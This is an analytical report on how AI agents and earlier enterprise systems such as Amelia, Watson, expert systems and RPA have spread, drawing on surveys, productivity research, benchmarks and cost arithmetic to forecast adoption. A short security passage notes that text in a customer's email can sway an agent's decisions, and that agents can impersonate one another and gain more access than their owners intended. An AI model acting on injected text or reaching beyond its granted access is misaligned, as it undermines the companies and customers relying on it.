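SEB's Aida had about 200 customer chats a day and solved 71% of them, or about 52,000 a year. If three people maintained it, at 1,800 hours a year each, the upkeep came to about six minutes per solved chat, less than the ten minutes an employee might have needed. A bank with a third as many chats, but the same subjects to cover, would have spent almost 19 minutes of upkeep on each solved chat, so it would have lost time even though the software worked just as well. The size of the team is a guess, but upkeep per chat would rise in the same way as the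 number of chats fell for any team whose work does not depend on the number of customers.

Weak technology and a small organisation together explain why Amelia suited Nordnet less well than SEB. Both banks used the same software, but Nordnet's smaller size mattered only because Amelia needed so much upkeep. A product that needed a third of the work would have suited Nordnet as well as Amelia suited SEB. Either a better product or a larger organisation might have been enough.

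The cancer hospitals provide a closer comparison. Bumrungrad's specialists found their adapted version of Watson redundant, while the general doctors at UB Songdo in Mongolia followed the same version almost without exception. The two hospitals differed in other ways, but STAT found more widely that hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more. Watson's usefulness depended on how much it added to what the doctors already knew, so neither weak software nor a slow organisation explains the result.

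Local practice also mattered. Doctors in Copenhagen had found Watson too American, but Taiwan follows the same treatment guidelines as the United States. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center expected Watson's advice to be useful there. His doctors would still have to adjust it, because their patients often receive lower doses.

### What happened to the expert systems of the 1980s

The best evidence from outside the 2010s is Gill's follow-up of expert systems from a 1987 catalogue. About a third were still thriving five years later. If the others disappeared at a steady rate, about a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year. Forecasters had also expected a $4 billion market for expert systems, but it was about a tenth of that size, a much larger error than in any of the sales forecasts for RPA.

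Gill blames management rather than performance, which supports the organisational explanation. Gill cites reluctant users, departing developers, changed priorities, and often poor hand-overs from the people who built a system to those who had to maintain it.

There are two reasons to doubt that organisations were the whole problem. First, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) point out in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* that the catalogue listed systems companies had already reported as successes. Systems too weak to work would mostly have disappeared before 1987, so Gill's sample contains few technical failures. Second, losing a developer ends a system only if it depends on that person to update its rules, so some of the causes Gill calls managerial also reflect the technology's reliance on hand-entered knowledge.

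*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gave a more favourable picture of the same technology. It found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. This does not contradict Gill, because companies tend to write about a system while it is working and seldom write about its end. Also, 97% of the papers had appeared since 1986, so most probably described young systems.

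Nurminen and colleagues studied eight expert systems that Nokia's research centre developed between 1986 and 1990. They had helped build these systems and chose the most influential ones, so the sample favours success. They list five as still at least partly in use about 12 years later, but put a question mark beside two of them.

RFT helped engineers to design radio circuits, partly with rules collected from experienced colleagues. The prototype was easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date proved too hard, and only the graphical interface survived. CabCon designed cables, but customers needed more kinds of cable than its rules could produce, and users had no convenient way to correct its suggestions. Its use remained limited and mainly experimental. DXCON, which worked out the equipment for telephone exchanges, was used successfully on several hundred deliveries. It ended because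 the market for fixed-line exchanges shrank, not because of weak technology or a slow organisation.

Nurminen and colleagues disagreed with the common advice to keep expert systems narrow. They concluded that a narrow system can do a whole task well but becomes useless if the task changes, while a system that covers a wider field roughly and leaves an expert to finish the work can survive the change.

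### The productivity J-curve

Slow reorganisation can also be an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, firms have to develop new processes, products and skills. National accounts record the machines firms buy but measure most of this investment poorly.

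A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the better way of working that the ten developed isn't counted as output. The next year all 100 work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates that year's improvement because the redesign contributed to it but isn't counted as an input. On a graph, the dip and the rise look roughly like a letter J.

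When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the American figures for unrecorded investment connected with computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 came out 15.9% above the official level. Their earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), *The Productivity J-Curve*, put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened by only about 0.3% a year after that. The working paper found a strong effect for software, a weaker one for hardware and a "small but growing" one for AI.

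Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures, and that the electric motor and the internal combustion engine took about 25. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. SEB, whose Amelia service stayed small, now uses this history to argue that companies should redesign their work around AI agents instead of adding agents to existing processes.

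During the dip in a J-curve, a slow success looks the same as a failure, which weakens the J-curve as an explanation. Supporters of Watson for Oncology could have said in 2017 that hospitals were still adapting, but no rise followed before IBM withdrew the product. People also chose steam and electricity as examples because those technologies had succeeded. They show how long a successful technology can take, but they do not help to identify one in advance.

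### A test on American manufacturers

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the J-curve inside individual firms, using a US Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants in 2021 and separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar tools from before large language models.

Plants that used more AI were less productive than otherwise similar plants, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use (the typical gap between a plant and the average). Tracking the same firms from 2012 to 2017 showed a loss of around 2%. Between 2017 and 2021, the early adopters still in business grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. The J-curve predicts this pattern, but the later growth figures leave out firms that closed during the dip.

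A third method gives a loss of about 44%. It is meant to correct for the possibility that better-run plants are more likely to choose AI, which would hide losses caused by AI. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what was holding AI back. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used more AI, and the method works only if that answer had no other connection with productivity. That is debatable, because a manager who notices that the plant lacks expertise may also be a better manager. In two groups of plants where the answer did not predict AI use, the researchers found no significant productivity difference between plants that gave different answers, which is reassuring. Still, the 44% applies only to the plants for which expertise tipped the decision, about 3% of the sample, so the losses of 1% to 2% are a safer guide to the typical plant.

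The details support the organisational explanation. Plants at least 25 years old suffered most. The researchers estimate that nearly half of these plants' loss came from dropping established management practices, such as making sure workers knew the production targets. Plants that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, so the dip involved real disruption as well as gaps in the accounts.

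The survey also asked what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 43% of plant managers mentioned cost and 28% the difficulty of finding a use for it. Only 12% mentioned expertise, 9% employees' attitudes and 1% uncertainty about regulations or standards. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI use was linked to a plant's use of cloud computing and predictive software, but not to its earlier productivity. It concludes that a lack of organisational readiness is a key barrier. However, the answers about cost and finding a use also fit the weak-technology explanation, because those managers may have judged the tools of 2021 correctly.

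The study's biggest gap for a forecaster is that it does not show how long the dip lasted. The survey did not record the year each plant adopted AI, so McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains overtook the losses.

### What each cause predicts for AI agents

Weak technology best explains why the products of the 2010s covered so few subjects, while organisational causes better explain why companies abandoned some systems that worked. Better models will therefore help, but limits on system access and permissions will restrict how much. An agent finishes a request only if it understands the request, can reach the necessary systems and has permission to act. If, for example, it understands 80% of requests, can reach the systems for half of those, and has permission to act on half of the requests still left, it finishes 20%, about the share Amelia managed at Credit Suisse. Perfect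 understanding would raise that to 25%, while access to every system would raise it to 40% with the same model.

| Cause | Would a better model remove it? | Prediction for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge entered by hand | Largely | Set-up gets much faster where procedures exist in writing, and stays slow where they exist only in employees' heads |
| No access to the customer's data | Only in part | Agents spread first inside software that already holds the data, and later across separate old systems |
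| Requests outside the script | Largely | The share of requests resolved rises with new models, without developers writing new scripts |
| Advice that tells experts nothing new | Only if it outperforms the experts and they can verify that | Less experienced staff gain most from advice, while experts use agents mainly to save time |
| Cost of surrounding staff and consultants | In part | Smaller organisations join in if upkeep gets cheaper, and otherwise large ones keep their lead |
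| Responsibility for errors | Where the worry is accuracy, but not where law or contract requires a person | Agents prepare work for approval long before they act alone, especially where mistakes are expensive |

The timing of adoption should help to separate the two explanations. If weak models are the main obstacle, use should jump at many companies soon after a much better model appears, even at those that have changed nothing else. If organisations are the obstacle, companies with access to the same model will adopt it at different rates. Those with modern systems and clear approval rules will move faster, and older companies will take longer, as the older factories did. The J-curve also implies that some early adopters will look worse than their competitors for a time, so a disappointing first year is weak evidence that agents have failed.

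## How far AI agents have spread, measured by the same stages

Data from 2026 on the spread of AI agents give some support to both explanations of what held back the 2010s products, weak technology and slow organisations. The figures need careful reading because "adopting agents" can mean as many different things as "adopting Amelia" did.

### The McKinsey survey

The most detailed survey is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published by the consulting firm McKinsey. It reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries to an online questionnaire that ran from 4 May to 8 June. About a third worked for large organisations (those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue). McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. It defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves, which is close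 to the definition used here.

Among large organisations, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the share stayed at about 22%. The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share experimenting fell from 25% to 16%. Most of the year's growth therefore came from companies that already had agents and expanded their use. The survey did not follow a fixed group of companies, so some of the change could be due to differences in who answered.

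About 29% of respondents in the two size groups combined were scaling agents somewhere, but no more than 12% reported doing so in any one function. The leading functions were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The shares for all 11 functions add up to 84%, so the organisations scaling agents were doing so in about three functions each on average.

Respondents also decided for themselves whether they were "scaling." McKinsey offered three levels of use (experimenting, piloting and scaling), so a company where one team uses an agent every day had to call that either piloting or scaling. Deloitte counted a company as having scaled only if it had at least 50 robots. Of the respondents who described their own use of AI, 44% were top executives, and Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

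### Why other counts are higher or lower

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production, excluding chatbots that are merely "agentish". Forrester blames companies' lack of readiness, not the technology.

Firms that sell help with agents tend to publish figures based on looser definitions of adoption. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, found 62% of large enterprises were deploying agents, which could include pilots. Among the large organisations McKinsey surveyed, 57% were piloting or scaling agents, close to KPMG's figure, and 73% were at least experimenting, close to Forrester's three-quarters. The surveys mostly agree about large companies, and their headline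 figures differ because each firm counted a different stage.

Official American figures are much lower. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks, but it asks about AI of any kind, so its results are a rough upper limit on the use of agents. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the data by the consultant Kent Applied. In October the Bureau had to change "Artificial Intelligence" in the question to "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The change seems to have had little effect, as the share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new.

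Company size explains part of the gap with McKinsey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six surveys and finds that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI by early October. But nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents, at companies of all sizes, reported regular AI use. People who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than the average manager. The Census survey covers business conditions in general, so its respondents should be more typical, though only about 10% of the firms contacted responded when it included extra questions on AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

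AI use generally rises with firm size, but the smallest American firms are an exception. In Willison's chart, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 22.1% of those with ten to 19. A sole trader can use an AI subscription without an integration project or a committee's approval. But this kind of use seldom involves agents connected to a company's systems, and the smaller organisations in McKinsey's survey made no progress with such agents in a year.

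### Profits

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That was about the same as a year earlier, although the share scaling some kind of AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, also unchanged. These figures cover all AI, so the contribution of agents alone must be smaller.

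Individuals were much more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive. The time employees save can fail to show up in a company's accounts, as EY had warned RPA buyers. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's 6% had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the idea that gains depend on reorganisation but doesn't prove it, because a manager who credits AI with a big increase in profit may also be more likely to describe changes at work as fundamental.

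*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less effect. 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most of those three years came before agents worked well, so the result is a better guide to chatbots and writing assistants than to current agents.

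### Job cuts expected and job cuts made

McKinsey asked the same question about jobs two years running. The table compares the change in total employment that respondents at organisations using AI expected it to cause over the next year with the change respondents later reported.

| Effect of AI on total employment | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
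| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Fewer than half as many respondents reported job cuts as had expected them. Respondents had also overestimated job growth, and the most common outcome was little change. Most people answered in only one of the two years, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 who answered in both. The share expecting cuts then rose.

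In Census Bureau survey data from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, about 2% of firms using AI reported employment reductions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. The 2% doesn't contradict McKinsey's 14%, because most of the firms counted are small, and most small firms have few jobs to cut.

Companies are much better at forecasting whether they will use AI at all. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study of the Census data, found that businesses' predictions six months ahead were within two percentage points of actual use on average. That was a large error when few firms used AI. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Their forecasts then improved. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within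 six months, and just over 21% were. The Bureau's study often found no clear link between firms' reasons for adopting AI, such as automating employees' tasks, and what later happened in their industries.

The same division appeared in the forecasts of the 2010s, when analysts were fairly good at predicting software sales but bad at predicting how much work the software would replace.

### Survival, and the table of stages

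Most agents are too new for anyone to know how many will last. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026) gives an early indication from a catalogue of 3,980 documented AI deployments. Of the 153 from 2023 whose status it could assess, 97% still have public evidence online. The expert systems Gill followed up fared far worse, but he telephoned their owners, whereas a web page can stay online after the project it describes has ended. The sample also favours publicised successes.

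The catalogue is more useful as a measure of vendors' claims. Of 1,107 improvements that vendors gave as percentages, 69.7% were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if vendors had reported exact measurements. Many of the numbers must be rounded estimates, and the median claim, a 40% improvement, is best treated as an estimate.

| Stage | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Enterprise leaders (Forrester) | Say they are adopting agents | About 75% |
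| Pilot or later | Large organisations (McKinsey) | Any use of agents, including experiments | 73% |
| Production | Enterprises (Forrester) | Meaningful production, beyond simple chatbots | "A small minority" |
| Scale | Large organisations (McKinsey) | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Scale | Smaller organisations (McKinsey) | The same | 22% |
| Scale | All respondents (McKinsey) | Scaling agents in the leading function | 12% |
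| Measured effect | Organisations using AI (McKinsey) | Any effect on operating profit, from any AI | 37% |
| Survival | AI deployments from 2023 (AIUseCaseHub) | Public evidence still online | 97%, from a favourable sample |

The rows for production and scale seem to conflict, because a company must reach production before scale. Most likely, many of McKinsey's respondents were scaling tools that Forrester would not count as agents, or had just begun to scale them. The 37% figure reflects respondents' opinions about profit, which seldom rest on a comparison of results with and without AI, so agents have reached the measured-effect stage at few companies.

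### What the models can do

AI agents' capability has grown much faster than their use. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, each with a client's brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of redrawing a client's engagement ring in a 3D design program. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators rate its work at least as good as the professional's.

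The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. About eight months later the best score was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, from its rival OpenAI.

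Some of the increase may come from a better set-up around the models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. Companies can copy this set-up, so it is as useful to a buyer as an improvement in the model itself.

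An agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects saves less than 41.3% of the work, because somebody has to find out which projects succeeded. If a firm has 100 projects that would each take a professional ten hours, and checking an agent's version takes one hour, the firm spends 100 hours checking and 590 hours redoing the 59 failures. The total is 690 hours instead of 1,000, a saving of 31%. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, the firm would have spent 1,075 hours, more than without the agent. Success rates can therefore rise for some time without helping employers, then begin to matter quite suddenly.

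The index also leaves out much of what an employee has to know. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models, the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, still did not meet the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work that earns 65% of the marks may be a useful draft, but someone still has to finish it.

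### Coding agents, where most of the old obstacles were small

Programmers have had the most dramatic results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. GitHub rebuilt the program behind its own coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer, with a team behind him, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

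In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large organisations were scaling coding agents. Across organisations of all sizes, 32% of respondents said theirs had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with these agents. These decisions are a measurable change in what companies spend and a risk to businesses that sell software.

Several of the obstacles that stopped Watson and Amelia hardly exist in programming. The agent can read the existing code, so nobody has to teach it the subject by hand. The code is already in one place that the agent can search, unlike the medical records at MD Anderson. An agent can run tests to find many of its own mistakes, and a company can undo a bad change. Programmers already reviewed one another's code, so companies had a procedure for approving an agent's work. Rewriting an existing program suits agents especially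 well because the old program shows what the new one has to do.

Coding agents are therefore strong evidence that better models can quickly change a kind of work if the organisation around it is ready. They are weaker evidence about claims handling or procurement, where information is scattered across systems and a wrong payment may be hard to reverse.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer-service assistant with OpenAI in early 2024. Klarna said that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said the average resolution time fell from 11 minutes to under two.

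Klarna's figures fit together only with an extra assumption. If an employee would have spent 11 minutes on each conversation, the 2.3 million conversations would have taken about 420,000 hours, or the work of 2,800 people at 150 hours a month. The estimate of 700 is right if employees handled about four chats at once, or if most of the 11 minutes was waiting. The estimate is more believable because Klarna chose the lower figure.

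Klarna's two-thirds share is no better than the 71% SEB reported for Aida, but Klarna's assistant had about 77,000 chats a day in more than 35 languages, while Aida had 200 a day in Swedish. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, which is better evidence than containment that customers got what they needed. The need to enter knowledge by hand and requests outside the script had become much smaller obstacles.

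In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Late that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time jobs, 22% more than at launch. Most of the gain came in the first month, and the remaining third of conversations proved harder to automate, much as the last subjects did for the chatbots of the 2010s.

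In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime, and took the case to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying that it had not considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant.

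The bank's own figure did not justify the cuts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 330 hours, the work of nine people rather than 45. The voice bot may have worked as intended, but the bank assumed that fewer calls meant it needed fewer staff, without checking how many calls remained. Better models won't prevent this error, and it helps to explain why McKinsey's respondents expected so many more job cuts than they reported.

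### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Responsibility for errors has changed less than any other obstacle. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the biggest difficulty, and the teams had succeeded largely by keeping their agents under close human control. Models have improved since then, so ten steps is probably too low for late 2026.

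Companies do not seem to be relaxing these controls quickly, however. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies with autonomous agents whether they let the agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, without human review, or are preparing to within a year. The share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Part of the fall probably comes from a different set of respondents, since so many companies are unlikely to have changed their policy in a month. The figure also includes companies that only plan to allow such changes. Even so, it gives no sign that confidence was growing while the models improved.

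Access to data also remains a problem. Forrester describes companies that connect a dozen agents without a shared record of what each one does, so the agents duplicate work and become inconsistent with one another. It warns that agents added to processes designed for people save time on individual tasks without changing much else, as happened with the first electric motors in factories.

### Running costs, security and dependence on the supplier

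An RPA robot costs about the same whether it copies ten invoices a night or 1,000, up to the limit of its licence. An agent's cost rises with use, because model suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Suppose an agent handling an insurance claim reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 at each step. Each step costs $0.40 for reading and $0.08 for writing, so a ten-step claim costs $4.80. A cheaper model or a discount for rereading the same text would reduce this a good deal. For comparison, Juniper Research had expected a bank chatbot to save about $0.70 per conversation.

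Agents cost more to run on harder tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one set of demanding benchmark tests. That is very cheap if the task would take a professional a day, but far too expensive for a password reset. O'Shei concludes that engineers should use such models only when cheaper ones fail. Companies would then also have to build and maintain a system for passing tasks from one model to another.

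About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. The organisations that gained most from AI reported this most in programming, where 18% had limited their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of the others. Costs seem to limit heavy users more than they deter beginners. In the coming year, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI.

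Security is a bigger concern for agents than it was for RPA robots. An RPA robot also has a password, but it can only carry out the steps its developer wrote. An agent decides how to use its access, and text in a customer's email may influence that decision. In a Forrester survey, 49% of people responsible for security decisions named agents as a concern. Forrester adds that agents can impersonate one another and gain more access than their owners intended, and that companies lose track of how many they have. More than half of enterprises reported this uncontrolled spread even after adopting a recognised set of AI risk guidelines. Every action also needs a record that would satisfy an auditor, which still costs too much for many companies.

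Companies that use agents also depend on the supplier's decisions about its model. According to its notices, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, suspended access to it, apologised to customers for the disruption, and then restored access. Hospitals that used Watson for Oncology depended on IBM in the same way, since the software ran on IBM's cloud. An agent is easier to move to a rival's model than Watson was, but a company would have to retest it before trusting it with the same work.

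### Gartner's 40%

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Blake's article and many others repeat this prediction. Later findings support all three reasons. By 2026 a fifth of McKinsey's respondents were limiting AI use because of cost, and Forrester found that uncertain returns were keeping companies at the pilot stage and that written policies did not control agents.

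Gartner's predicted cancellation rate can't be checked for another year, and will be hard to check even then. Nobody keeps a list of agent projects, and Gartner did not specify whether projects begun after June 2025 count. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents had real ones, so people could disagree about which projects involve agents at all. McKinsey's survey can't settle the question because it counts organisations, not projects. A company that tries ten agents, drops five and scales two has cancelled half its projects, but McKinsey records it as scaling.

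If companies cancel 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, that would also be an ordinary result. At the rate Gill's expert systems disappeared, about 42% of them would have gone in the two and a half years that Gartner's forecast covers. Those were established systems, while many agent projects are still trials, which companies expect to drop more often. Even after those cancellations, the remaining agent projects could be handling far more work than all the expert systems ever did.

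## Working out a forecast for AI agents from the record

By mid-2026, 40% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling AI agents in at least one business function. As an example, this section forecasts when that share will reach 80%. The method has six steps: writing a question that a published figure can settle, choosing a reference class, taking a base rate from it, estimating a growth rate, adjusting for known differences, and stating a range with the evidence that would change it.

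### A question that a published figure can settle

A forecast of when "most big firms will use agents" can't be scored, because people can disagree about what "most", "big", "use" and "agents" mean. McKinsey's survey can settle all four if the forecast instead gives the year in which the survey will first report that at least 80% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling agents in one or more functions. So far, the survey has reported 27% in 2025 and 40% in 2026.

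The choice of which stage of adoption to forecast matters a great deal. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that 62% of respondents' organisations, large and small, were at least experimenting with agents. A question about experiments might be settled within a year or two, but the answer would be of little use to an investor or an employer.

McKinsey's figure relies on what managers say about their own companies. Payment records avoid that problem. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index from Ramp, a business payments company, in which 55.9% of American businesses in the sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the index counts a single cheap subscription the same as a company-wide system, so it is a better measure of buying than of scaling.

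The forecaster should also decide in advance what happens if the survey changes, because McKinsey has altered its definition of AI use several times since 2017. A simple rule is to void the question if the definition of an agent or the list of stages changes substantially.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class of the best-known cases, such as MD Anderson's Watson project and Facebook M, would contain too many failures and make agents look unlikely to spread.

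Forecasters also make the opposite mistake. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes its adoption timeline from the past spread of comparable technologies. Like steam and electricity, those technologies can show how long success takes but not how likely it is.

A better approach is to choose the class by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as "software sold to companies to do clerical or professional work, whose adoption somebody measured at least three times". Three series in the record meet this rule. In Deloitte's surveys, the share of companies that had started with automation peaked at 73%, and the share using it at scale stopped at 13%. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations using any kind of AI in at least one function rose from 47% in 2018 to 89% in 2026, making it the only one of the three series to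 pass 80%.

That is a very weak base rate, since it rests on only three series, two of them from the same surveys. It is still a reason to take seriously the possibility that agents never reach 80%. RPA did not reach 80% even on the loosest definition of having started, and the question about agents is about use at scale, which is a stricter test.

Adoption can also spread unevenly, as it did in the McKinsey series. The share stayed between 50% and 58% for several years after 2018, then rose to 72%, 78% and 88% in successive surveys after generative AI arrived. A forecaster in 2022 would reasonably have concluded that the share had stopped growing.

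Gill's survival rate for expert systems does not directly answer the question, because it applies to single systems and the question is about companies. If a company scales agents in three functions, and each system has the one-in-three chance of lasting five years that Gill found, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Most projects can therefore fail while most companies still count as users. One new chief executive can cancel all three systems, so the outcomes would not be fully independent and the true figure would be lower.

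### Personal computers, cloud software and consumer AI

Many people would object that agents resemble personal computers more than they resemble RPA. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared generative AI with the personal computer by asking American workers a question closely modeled on one in a 1984 government survey. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC launched, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, 27% used generative AI for theirs. Bick, Blandin and Deming called the two rates of adoption at work about equal in the working paper, but found in the later journal version of the same title that generative AI was adopted faster.

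The result depends on the start date chosen. Counting from an earlier language model would make the adoption of generative AI look slower. The 1984 question also covered any computer, so it would have counted people at terminals connected to older machines, which makes PC adoption look faster than it was. More importantly for this forecast, the comparison counts workers rather than companies, and an employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

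Cloud software spread the same way. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online storage company Box, who recalled that in the early 2010s frustrated employees signed up for Box accounts themselves and brought them into their companies. This kind of unofficial adoption helps explain why workers report more AI use than firms do, but Levie's account is a recollection and includes no growth rate. Agents are also harder to bring in unofficially because they need access to the company's systems.

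Growth rates do exist for consumer and worker use of generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, up ten percentage points in a year. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

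### The S-curve and log-odds

A forecaster needs a rule for how the share grows to turn figures like these into a date. Simple compounding fails because, if the share of large organisations scaling agents kept growing by the same factor as it did between the two surveys, it would reach 80% in late 2027 and pass 100% in spring 2028.

New technologies usually follow something closer to an S-curve. They spread slowly while few people have them, fastest when about half do, and slowly again when only the reluctant are left. This curve is convenient to work with in odds, the share that has the technology divided by the share that doesn't. A share of 40% gives odds of 40/60, or 0.67, and a share of 80% gives odds of 80/20, or 4. On a standard S-curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. They can rise without limit while the share stays below 100%.

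Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a share p, turns that repeated multiplication into addition, so the S-curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The log-odds are −0.99 at 27%, −0.41 at 40%, 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%.

Between McKinsey's two surveys, the log-odds rose by 0.59. The surveys ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and from 4 May to 8 June 2026, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. They were about ten months apart, so the slope is about 0.69 a year, and agents would reach 50% at the end of 2026 and 80% in January 2029. Treating the surveys as a year apart would lower the slope to 0.59 a year and move those dates to early 2027 and around mid-2029.

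A slope of 0.69 means that the odds double every year. From 40 users to 60 non-users in May 2026, the ratio rises to 80 to 60 (a 57% share) in May 2027, 160 to 60 (73%) in May 2028 and 320 to 60 (84%) in May 2029.

The share of companies using RPA at scale rose from 3% in September 2017 to 13% in mid-2020. That gives a similar slope, about 0.55, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because half of the rise came between the 2018 and 2019 surveys, when Deloitte changed its unit from robots to automations. The slope is 0.80 for that year and 0.44 for the rest of the period. After 2020 the share at scale did not grow.

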